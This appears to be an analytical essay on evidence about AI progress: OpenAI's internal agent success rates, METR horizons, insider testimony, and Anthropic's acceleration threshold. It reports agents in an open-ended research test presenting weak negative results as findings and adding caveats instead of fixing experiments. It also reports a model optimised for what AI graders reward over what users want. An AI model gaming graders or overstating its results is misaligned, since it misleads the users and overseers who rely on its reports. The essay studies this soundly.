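OpenAI has measured how often its researchers' AI agents succeed, which is better evidence than opinions. These agents are models that can run programs and work through a task by themselves. Slow adoption can't explain their failures, because the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

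OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an earlier edition, describes the method. An AI program reads records of the agents' work, estimates how long a person would have needed for each task, and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain. Nobody outside the company can check the judgements, and the excluded tasks may well be the messier ones, since those are the hardest to judge.

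By this measure, agents working alone completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. These are real requests from people who wanted the results, so the models have become more useful to OpenAI's researchers, unless the researchers changed what they asked for. The Russian site iXBT notes in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI warns of this possibility. Progress will look slower than it is if researchers hand over harder jobs as their trust grows, and faster if they learn which jobs to avoid handing over.

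The success rate also depends heavily on the kind of work.

| Task | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

Delegating a task to an agent saves time only if checking the agent's work takes less time than the success rate multiplied by the time the task would take a person. Suppose a researcher would need three hours for a task, and a failed attempt is no use to her. Before subtracting the time spent checking, an agent would have saved her an average of 41 minutes at March's 23% success rate and 83 minutes at October's 46%. If checking takes an hour, delegating would have lost her an average of 19 minutes in March and saved her 23 in October.

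This may be why people using the same model disagree so much about its value. A programmer whose tests run in two minutes gains even from an agent that usually fails. An editor who has to reread every line may gain nothing, even if the agent usually gets the work right. Checking can be slow even at OpenAI. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person a lot of effort to correct.

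More agent work has not yet brought a matching rise in the pace of OpenAI's research. According to iXBT, the work agents did each day rose elevenfold, from half a working day per researcher to 5.7 working days. OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the ECI, only a little above Epoch AI's trend of 14. Much of the agents' work came too late in the year to affect models already on sale, so the comparison may change in 2027.

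### How Naam gets his ratios

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, used these figures to criticize the benchmark charts. On 21 November 2026 he wrote that, at 80% success, the task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The scenario *AI 2027*, which forecast superintelligence within a few years, implied horizons more than 110 times as long as either company's. His figures for Google come from the company's model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

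METR has not measured an 80% horizon for every model, so Naam estimates the missing ones using a method he explained in an earlier essay for the blog Noahpinion. He converts a model's ECI score into a task length using Epoch AI's rule of thumb that every five points roughly double METR's horizon. This gives about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra. He then divides that length by the length of task that OpenAI's agents finished 80% of the time without help, which was about 15 minutes in July. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the result is about 16.

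His November article also has a second pair of ratios, 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google. For these he used an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model anywhere on 1 September, instead of matching each company's data to its own models. The ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

Naam's extrapolated figure of 26.7 hours is probably far too long. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is for 50% success. In METR's original study, the time at 50% success was four to six times the time at 80%, which would put the November figure at about five to seven hours for 80% success. This estimate is rough because the new tasks are harder than the old ones. Even so, much of the 133-fold gap seems to come from Naam's extrapolation, and little of it from any difference between tests and real work. The 33-fold ratio fits the estimate better, because 33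 times 12 minutes is 6.6 hours.

But the two sides of that ratio may be based on different measures of human time. METR times newcomers to each task, and on METR's own software, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's time estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, a task estimated at 12 minutes could take a newcomer one to three and a half hours. The ratio would then fall from 33 to between two and seven.

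Naam wrote in the earlier essay that this was not a like-for-like comparison, and he has since responded to three objections: that the ECI may not be the best measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some tasks are impossible. The objection about Anthropic is hard to settle because OpenAI's records can't show how well Anthropic's models work, and Naam complains that Anthropic has published much less about its own models.

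He is right about the most common misreading of METR's chart. Someone who sees "12 hours" and gives an agent work that would take a colleague a day and a half will usually be disappointed. In May, Marcus had complained in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a chart of 50% success did not address reliability.

### A lower level or a slower rate

A constant gap between the benchmark and real work, like a constant error in METR's human times, leaves the rate of progress unchanged. Kwa and colleagues pointed out that their trend would matter even if every horizon were wrong by a factor of ten. If real work always lagged the benchmark by a factor of 33, AI would be able to do a given job about five doublings later than the chart implied, or 18 months at METR's latest rate.

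Naam also argues that the gap is widening, which would be evidence that progress is slowing. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

A rough check is to fit METR's curve to the two success rates OpenAI published for each month, treating the two ranges as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their midpoints on a logarithmic scale.

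| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The horizon at 80% success has barely moved, as Naam says, but the horizon at 50% has doubled about every five months. That is slower than METR's 3.6 months but faster than its first estimate of seven months, which people already considered very fast. The two horizons grew at different rates because the agents improved most on long tasks. Doubling a task's length halved the odds of success in March but cut them by only 37% in October. This slower decline raised the 50% horizon a lot and left the 80% horizon close to where it was.

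The figures for 80% are uncertain because the curve has to extend from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. But they agree with Naam's reading of the data, which includes short tasks. It is also plausible that performance on short tasks improved less. An agent that fails a ten-minute job has probably misunderstood the request or lacked some information, and the ability to work longer doesn't fix either problem.

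Some requests can't succeed whoever attempts them, perhaps because the data are missing or the researcher's idea doesn't work. OpenAI's agents completed only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. If the other 14% were all impossible, and the same share of longer tasks was too, leaving them out would raise the implied 80% horizon to 17 minutes in March and 32 in October, a doubling time of seven or eight months. Impossible tasks could therefore explain why the 80% horizon seemed not to grow, but they would account for only about a factor of two in the gap between benchmarks and real work.

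The internal data show a much lower level than the benchmarks and somewhat slower growth. Without figures for 2024 or 2025, they can't show whether that growth has sped up or slowed.

### Checkable and open-ended work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they doubt the assumption in many forecasts of explosive progress that rapid gains on checkable tasks will let AI take over research.

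Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) base *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* mainly on a new kind of test. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, so that no agent could have seen the answers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

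The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of two and one out of six. The agents had proposed much the same directions as the human researchers, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the money unspent.

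The agents' response to criticism is more revealing than the scores. They had instructions to get reviews from other AI systems, and over dozens of rounds none of those reviews recommended acceptance. These systems identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents needed to start again with a better experiment, but they added caveats instead.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Good conferences also reject most of what people submit. A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways, so the failures weren't due to one badly chosen model. But newer models have since overtaken both, and calling the gap "growing" requires results from at least two dates. If METR is right that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks, the gap between those and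 easy-to-score tasks can widen without progress slowing on either.

It's also doubtful that being checkable matters most. In OpenAI's data the worst category is code for running and serving models, which people can test, while TechRadar gives a success rate of 69% for communication, which has no answer key. An AI judge may simply score status reports more leniently than programs. But a job can also be hard because it involves a large existing system, or because one mistake ruins it. Transformer repeats METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. Few of METR's tasks penalize a single mistake severely or require the model to budget a scarce resource, which Kirgis and colleagues' agents did badly.

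### Problems nobody had solved

In 2026 models solved problems whose answers nobody had known, so no company could have trained its model on those answers. If training towards the tests explained most of the rise in scores, models should do badly on such problems. Naam mentions an OpenAI model's proof that settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Rodriguez describes how AI helped to settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

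These results show that the gains in mathematics were real, but they also fit well with the chasm argument and the rule about checking time, because mathematicians can check a proof. Nobody knows how many attempts failed for each one that worked, but this hardly matters when a program can reject bad proofs with very little computation, as it often can. A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries is therefore very useful to a mathematician, but it is useless to an accountant who has to check all hundred answers by hand.

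Elsewhere there are signs that scores overstate what users get. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) gives OpenAI's own results for GPT-6.2 Astra. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments, Astra scored 5.5 points above Fable 5.2 at about 5% of the cost, though Fable's score left out nine of the 122 tasks. On a set of legal assignments, Astra passed more than twice as often. Yet Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that most of the feedback on Astra was negative. He found it very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly and poor at working out what the user wanted. People who post opinions about new models are not typical users, but this pattern is what we would expect if a model were trained to satisfy a grader.

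Fable 5.2 got a warmer reception. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes asking it to turn a small keyboard with a few lit keys into a games console. He knew of no public instructions for this. It read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard and wrote six working games on the first try. He also told it to start a business that would earn him $20,000 a year. It considered 22 ideas, chose a newsletter about upcoming public works for equipment sellers, and read the agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. The games can be tested right away, but the newsletter will succeed only if people pay for it, which takes months to find out. Mollick concludes that the model is "almost" as good as most human experts at most work on a computer, with gaps that are becoming harder to describe.

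Many users would not notice any of this. Mowshowitz thinks Fable 5.2 is clearly better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for long or difficult tasks, but not appreciably better for everyday purposes. Everyday uses saturate in the same way as benchmarks. Once a model can write a good letter, a better model has little room to improve on it, so someone who uses AI only for letters may see no improvement.

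### Slow adoption

Organisations also take time to change. Narayanan argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026) that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Kapoor and colleagues give medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need to make sure that a drug is safe. A much better model might double the number of promising drugs within a year without any more patients receiving one. Someone counting new medicines would see no progress until the trials ended, and would then be measuring the effect of models that were several years old.

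## How to weigh what laboratory insiders say

Employees of the AI companies see new models months before anyone else and know which training runs failed, so much of the public's evidence about the newest models comes from what these employees choose to disclose. Many of them also own shares in the company they describe.

### Who gains from which story

An executive who is raising money has a financial incentive to deny a slowdown. The Star's *Is AI's meteoric rise beginning to slow?* (2024) reports that much of the investment in AI rested on the belief that enough computing power and data would produce a machine as able as a person. If larger models stopped improving, a company asking for billions to build them would have little to offer investors. OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion six weeks before Sam Altman posted "there is no wall".

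Anthropic's income depends heavily on how good its models are. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* reports that most of that income in 2025 came from developers and businesses that paid to use the models in their own work and products. In the same profile, Amodei calls himself one of the people most bullish about how fast AI will improve. That could be sincere belief, salesmanship or both.

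Ilya Sutskever had the opposite interest by late 2024. Safe Superintelligence, the company he founded after leaving OpenAI, had raised $1 billion, far too little to outspend Google. It had a better chance of competing if larger models had stopped bringing progress and the next advance would come from a new idea.

Investors' incentives can be harder to work out. Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm had invested in OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence, and many start-ups that build products on other companies' models. Those start-ups benefit if the leading models are about equally good, because they can then switch to the cheapest.

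Rivals pursuing other methods have stakes too, as do professional critics. Yann LeCun, who spent years at Meta arguing that language models were a dead end, left in late 2025 to found a company based on a different approach. Gary Marcus has built much of his public reputation on the limits of these models. Casey Newton, in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, suggests another motive, that people enjoy hearing AI is fake.

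An insider's motive for making a claim doesn't show that the claim is false, because the insider could have the same motive if it were true. Altman denied that there was a wall five weeks before OpenAI announced o3. Anyone who dismissed his post as sales talk may have been right about his motive, but would have badly underestimated progress over the next year.

### The argument for trusting insiders less

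Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, three Princeton computer scientists, made the best-known case against deferring to insiders in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, published on 18 December 2024. They pointed out that industry leaders had assured people for more than a year that ever larger models would keep bringing progress. Yet within weeks of the reports about Orion and its rivals, many insiders were saying that the old kind of scaling was over and that longer reasoning was the way forward.

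The essay argues that little new evidence had appeared in those weeks. GPT-4 had finished training more than two years earlier, so the excuse that its successors were merely late was becoming less and less convincing. Once one company had admitted to problems, the others could do so more easily, and they could all point to o1 as a different method.

Sutskever is the essay's main example. While he was at OpenAI, which needed money for huge training runs, he promoted scaling. At a start-up with much less money, he began to talk about running out of data, though others had made that point for years. The essay also cites a decade of confident forecasts about self-driving cars by the people building them.

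Narayanan and colleagues considered two reasons to trust insiders anyway. One is private information, but they estimated that it put insiders at most a few months ahead, because so many companies were close to the frontier. That is little help with a three-year forecast. The other is technical skill, but universities also have plenty of it, and the future of AI depends at least as much on business and society as on engineering.

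The best reply is that people should change their account when the evidence changes. OpenAI's own figures have since largely confirmed Sutskever's claim that pretraining had plateaued. His new job gave him a commercial reason to make the claim, but people who discounted it for that reason missed something true.

Learning about results a few months early can also be very useful. OpenAI announced o3 two days after the essay came out, and its researchers already knew the model's results by then. Still, this example partly favours the essay, in which three outsiders used public information to predict that longer reasoning could bring rapid gains in the short term.

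By 2026 the case for listening to insiders was stronger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, complains that people inside the companies had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research, and that outsiders had discounted it. Ryan Greenblatt, a careful outsider, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR later inspected Anthropic and estimated the total speed-up at about two times. The essay's advice to discount insiders works best for forecasts several years ahead, where insiders are guessing like everyone else, and worst for what is happening inside a company now.

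### How far a statement should move a listener

The useful question is how much likelier the statement is if it is true than if it is false. In the language of probability:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the statement if true / chance if false)

The percentages in this table are invented, and the listener starts at even odds.

| What happens | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Ratio | Listener's new estimate |
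|---|---|---|---|---|
| An executive says there is no wall | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 54% |
| The same executive pointedly doesn't say so | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 20% |
| An employee makes an unwelcome admission | 50% | 10% | 5 | 83% |
| The employee makes no such admission | 50% | 90% | 0.56 | 36% |

The executive's statement changes the listener's estimate by only four points, because he would very probably have made it whether or not it was true. His silence would be much more informative. Journalists report what executives say but seldom what they have stopped saying, so such silence is easy to miss.

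Several weak statements can add up to stronger evidence, but only if the speakers judge independently. Using the same invented percentages, five executives who each independently say "no wall" would raise the listener's estimate to 70%. If four of them are repeating the first, or all five are following the same advice about what investors like to hear, the estimate should stay near 54%.

The calculation also assumes that the speaker knows the answer. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the employee in the third row is guessing, and that a guesser would make the admission 30% of the time whether or not it was true. The overall chance of hearing the admission becomes 40% if it is true and 20% if it is false. The ratio falls from 5 to 2, and the listener ends up 67% confident instead of 83%. Insiders are more likely to be guessing about 2030 than about a finished training run, so their reports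 on the run deserve more weight than their forecasts.

Nobody can measure these percentages, so a listener who wants a particular answer can choose numbers that give it. It helps to judge speakers on both sides the same way. Someone who thinks Altman would deny a real slowdown 80% of the time should also estimate how often Marcus would announce a slowdown when there was none.

### What gives testimony more weight

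Statements against the speaker's interest deserve more weight, but they take some care to identify. In June 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told *Fortune* that the models in the company's laboratories were not far ahead of those the public could use for free. This went against the interest of a company that depended on high expectations, but only partly, because it also supported her point that OpenAI shared its technology widely.

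Claims are also easier to weigh when they are specific and have a date. In the same month, Murati told an audience at Dartmouth College that OpenAI would have PhD-level intelligence for specific tasks in about a year and a half. "PhD-level" is vague, but the deadline at least lets readers check the claim. Three months later, OpenAI reported that o1 had beaten people with PhDs on a set of difficult science questions.

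Legal liability makes a false statement riskier. An executive who exaggerates on a podcast risks embarrassment, but a company that sells shares using a document that misstates an important fact can owe investors their losses, even if nobody meant to deceive them. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* notes that regulators can also ask a company to substantiate its claims before the sale.

When insiders publish data, other people can look for mistakes the insiders missed or would rather not mention. Readers could see from OpenAI's log-perplexity figures that pretraining had been nearly flat for years, which no executive had said in those terms.

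The best evidence has been checked by an outsider willing to find fault. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion, but called the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR instead based its conclusion on its own tests and on the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field.

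### Nine claims and what came later

The table gives scores for some of the best-known claims that insiders and investors made in 2024 and 2025. It separates pretraining from capability as a whole, because most of the confusion came from mixing them up.

| Speaker and date | Claim | Pretraining | Capability as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, spring 2024 | GPT-5 would be a lot smarter than GPT-4 | No clear claim | Right |
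| Kevin Scott, Microsoft, May 2024 | Larger models were nowhere near diminishing returns | Misleading until 2026 | Right |
| Mira Murati, OpenAI, June 2024 | Internal models were not far ahead of free ones | Right | Hard to score, since o1-preview was three months away |
| Marc Andreessen, investor, autumn 2024 | Models were reaching the same ceiling | Largely right until 2026 | Wrong within weeks |
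| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, November 2024 | Scaling would probably continue | Too optimistic for 2025, right by 2026 | Right |
| Ilya Sutskever, Safe Superintelligence, November 2024 | Gains from pretraining had plateaued | Right until 2026 | No clear claim |
| Sam Altman, November 2024 | "There is no wall" | Misleading until 2026 | Right |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft, November 2024 | Scaling laws might not last, but a new one was emerging for reasoning | Fair | Right |
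| Sam Altman, July 2025 | GPT-5 had made him feel useless | No clear claim | Overstated the advance |

At Microsoft's developer conference, Scott, the company's chief technology officer, compared the computers behind successive models to a shark, an orca and a whale. He was right that a much larger computer was coming, but OpenAI did not publicly release a base model better than GPT-4.5 until 2026.

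Amodei's claim was Anthropic's main public answer to the reports that its largest model, Claude 3.5 Opus, had disappointed. Booth quotes him as saying that "there are always arguments" against scaling and that running out of data was only the latest. Amodei did not discuss how the model had performed. Anthropic's curve shows that its next gains came from post-training.

The prediction by Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, held up best, partly because he hedged. He told a conference that scaling laws were observations, like Moore's law, and that some doubt about them was healthy. He then pointed to the gains from using more computation when a model answers, which produced most of the next year's progress. Microsoft sells that computation, so this kind of scaling suited the company at least as well as scaling up training.

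Before GPT-5's release, Altman told the comedian Theo Von that the model had answered a question he couldn't, and that he had felt useless beside it. Listeners couldn't check that feeling or use it to tell whether GPT-5 had gained three points over o3 on the index or thirty. His 2024 claim that GPT-5 would be much smarter than GPT-4 was less striking but easy to score.

The optimists were largely right about capability, as were the pessimists about pretraining. But the optimists' success is weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems, because Altman, Amodei and Scott would very probably have said the same things if progress had been about to stall. The sample is also a small set of famous remarks, and a different selection could give a different result.

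Some people drew stronger conclusions from these claims than the speakers had. In *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, Sparks (2024) started from reported comments by OpenAI insiders about Orion and concluded that the era of exponential growth in AI might be ending. Sutskever overstated his own point in a talk that December, predicting that pretraining as people knew it would end. Two years later, pretraining was improving faster than at any time since GPT-4.

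### METR's inspection of Anthropic

The evidence improved a great deal in 2026, when Anthropic let outsiders examine its claims about speed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They did not try the unreleased models themselves.

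METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times, and not everyone on the team agreed.

The evidence METR could publish uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty is spread across tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

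When METR included models from all developers, it found that progress had sped up 1.4 times. This is close to the public index, where the best score has risen about 1.3 times as fast since GPT-5 as it did between o1-mini and GPT-5. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate Anthropic's acceleration, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

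Insiders could see more than outsiders partly because they had access to unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that METR had data on three recent ones, whose training ended between July and October. METR dated each model by when most employees could use it. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier estimate by Anthropic, which excluded the latest of these models, was about 1.7 times. He had doubted the view that the public models showed a single jump in 2026 and no change of pace, but considered it defensible until METR published the internal scores.

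METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, that guess implies Anthropic would have reached only about 1.2 times without AI's help. Anthropic's own staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed.

The employees' claim to be about 12 times as productive came from informal emoji polls, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) checks whether the claim could be true if progress had only doubled. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

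Progress comes from more training compute and better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, any speed-up has to come from better methods. Cotra estimates that methods would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall pace of progress to double, which is correct if they previously supplied between half and two thirds of progress. She widens the range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

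Researchers also need compute for experiments, and that has not increased to match. If labour and experiments matter equally, speeding up methods by 2 to 3 times takes the square of that in labour, or 4 to 9 times as much. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that labour has to increase about 10 times.

This shows that a 12-fold gain for each researcher is compatible with a twofold gain for the company. It doesn't confirm the 12-fold figure, because slightly different assumptions would give 5 or 20, and Cotra knew about the polls when she made the estimate.

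The assessment's great weakness is that readers can't check it. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a defence by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster.

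The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement, and METR has its own interests. It depends on companies for access, and it acknowledges that criticising redactions could reduce that access. It also looks more important if it finds that AI is speeding up. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed most of this itself, and its harsh review of the February report is a good reason to think that it doesn't simply write what Anthropic would like.

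METR also found no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within a year. It is not confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

METR's inspection showed how a true statement can mislead. Anthropic said publicly in its August risk report that AI was speeding up its progress, but not yet by a factor of two. METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote privately that the speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's warning threshold.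 Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that they had not.

### Anthropic's securities filing

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. As Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two. The comparison is with both its fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much and the progress it would expect now without AI's help. AI's work on research must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must be likely to bring further acceleration.

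Anthropic had to describe this threshold to investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before a company first sells shares to the public. The statement appeared on 26 October, and Anthropic amended it twice in the next fifteen days. Zinner compared the versions.

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
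| 2 November | It had failed to notice one in time in the past, and might "imminently" meet the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last version came five days after METR's report. The timing suggests the report had some influence, but Anthropic's own estimates may also have changed.

Liability makes these statements more believable than an executive's post, though not all to the same degree. Courts treat statements of fact more strictly than opinions or forecasts, for which a company is generally liable only if it didn't honestly hold them or left out facts that made them misleading. The statement that Anthropic has met the threshold rests on expectations about future models. Anthropic did not identify those models or say how much acceleration it expects from them. The day before, it had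 written that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

Lawyers also fill this kind of document with every risk they can think of, because investors sue over risks that a company left out and seldom over risks that never arrived. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Jay Ritter, who studies share sales at the University of Florida, on how common such long lists are. A statement that a company "may" meet a threshold would be weak evidence on its own.

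Anthropic's admission that it noticed an earlier acceleration only afterwards is the most valuable of the three. It concerns the past and is unflattering, and Anthropic left it out at first and added it a week later. It also means that even insiders can be late to notice a change of pace, which is a reason to doubt confident claims in either direction about the last few months.

### Whether warnings of dangerous speed serve the companies

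Laboratory insiders who say their AI is improving dangerously fast may be advertising it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the company's core business plan to be using AI to build better AI, and notes that Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Evidence that AI already speeds up Anthropic's research is therefore very good news for investors. Anthropic then raised $81.3 billion, according to tv3.lt's *„Claude“ kūrėja žengia į biržą*, beating the record that SpaceX had set a few months earlier.

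A company's warnings can also support rules that benefit it. OpenAI wants a common limit on pretraining error, which would hurt companies less the more they get out of reinforcement learning, and would make it harder for a rival to catch up through a huge pretraining run.

But the companies have also behaved in ways that don't fit the advertising theory. In August, Anthropic told the public that its figure was below two, though it could have rounded 1.97 up to 2 if it had wanted to boast of its speed. Reaching that threshold brings extra duties under Anthropic's own policy, including closer monitoring of its research and regular reports to outside reviewers, so the company had a reason unrelated to impressing investors for staying below it.

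Amodei's call for a slowdown also fits the theory poorly. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) quotes his September essay, in which he wrote that the industry "must slow the pace" at which it improves its models. Shareholders are paying for future growth, and few companies call for slower growth before a share sale. President Trump publicly disagreed with the call, as did Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, which had agreed to invest in Anthropic. A cynic can answer that Amodei risks little by asking everyone to slow down when rivals may refuse, and Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down alone.

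Anthropic probably gains most if people believe that its progress is very fast and that it can manage the danger. Mowshowitz's view that the filing treats the danger much too mildly is consistent with this. Readers should therefore be skeptical of both claims, and anyone who discounts the claim of speed as sales talk should be at least as doubtful that the risks are under control.

Some parts of OpenAI's figures are also more believable than others. The steep fall in error in 2026 calls for more caution, because it supports the policy OpenAI wants and OpenAI chose the test. The flat stretch before it is more believable. It doesn't support that policy, and it is embarrassing because it covers the period when Altman was denying that there was a wall. It also gave rivals a precise measure of how little OpenAI's base models had improved. A company inventing evidence for a speed limit would be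 unlikely to include nearly three years of little improvement.

In Anthropic's case, METR has already read unpublished evidence that would resolve much of this. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that the US Congress subpoena it. Lawmakers could examine it in private, which would address McCandlish's objection about helping competitors, and they would no longer have to guess how far to trust Anthropic or METR.
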